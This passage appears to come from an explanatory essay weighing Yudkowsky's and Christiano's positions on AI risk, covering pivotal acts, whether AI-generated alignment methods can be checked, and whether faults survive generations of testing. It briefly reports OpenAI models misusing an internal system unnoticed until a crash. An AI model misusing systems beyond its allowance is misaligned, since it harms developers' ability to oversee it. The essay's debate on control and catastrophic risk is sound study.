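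The record of AI incidents gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's staff didn't notice their models misusing an internal system until the misuse caused a crash, as Wentworth would expect. But they found out while they could still respond.

Researchers can gather better evidence with each new generation of models. When they find a serious fault in a model, they can check whether its predecessors had the same fault and whether the tests of the time could have caught it. If developers had usually caught and repaired such faults early, Wentworth would have reason to trust repeated tries more. A fault that had survived several generations of deliberate searching should worry Christiano, because more tries of the same kind might not reveal it either.

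### An output that people could check before using it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considers what a powerful but untrusted system could safely be used for. He thinks somebody has to perform a pivotal act, a step large enough to stop everyone else from building a system that kills people. In his view, no AI output is both powerful enough for this and simple enough for people to check before using it.

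Christiano expects trustworthy AI systems to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly how dangerous other systems are, so he rejects the demand for one decisive act. People can evaluate each contribution separately. This is a strong reply if the contributions together reduce the danger enough before somebody builds an uncontrollable system. Yudkowsky doubts that developers will have that much time.

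There may also be exceptions to Yudkowsky's rule. One commenter on the 2024 post thought that alignment might largely come down to finding the right mathematical formalism and proving theorems about it. The commenter would be as comfortable delegating that work to AI as delegating the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. People could check such proofs before using them. An engineer with 45 years of experience hoped this was right but doubted it, because his own designs hardly ever worked as expected in the real world. The same doubt applies to any formal proof about an objective, because the proof relies on a description of the world that may be wrong.

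The most persuasive evidence against Yudkowsky's view would be an AI-produced alignment method that people had been unable to find, could check fully in advance, and then used to make a stronger system safe. One success wouldn't prove that the method works for a far stronger system, but it would show that AI can produce useful methods that people can check even when they can't find them. Christiano should become less hopeful if AI systems' most valuable contributions are increasingly recommendations that people can evaluate only by acting on them.
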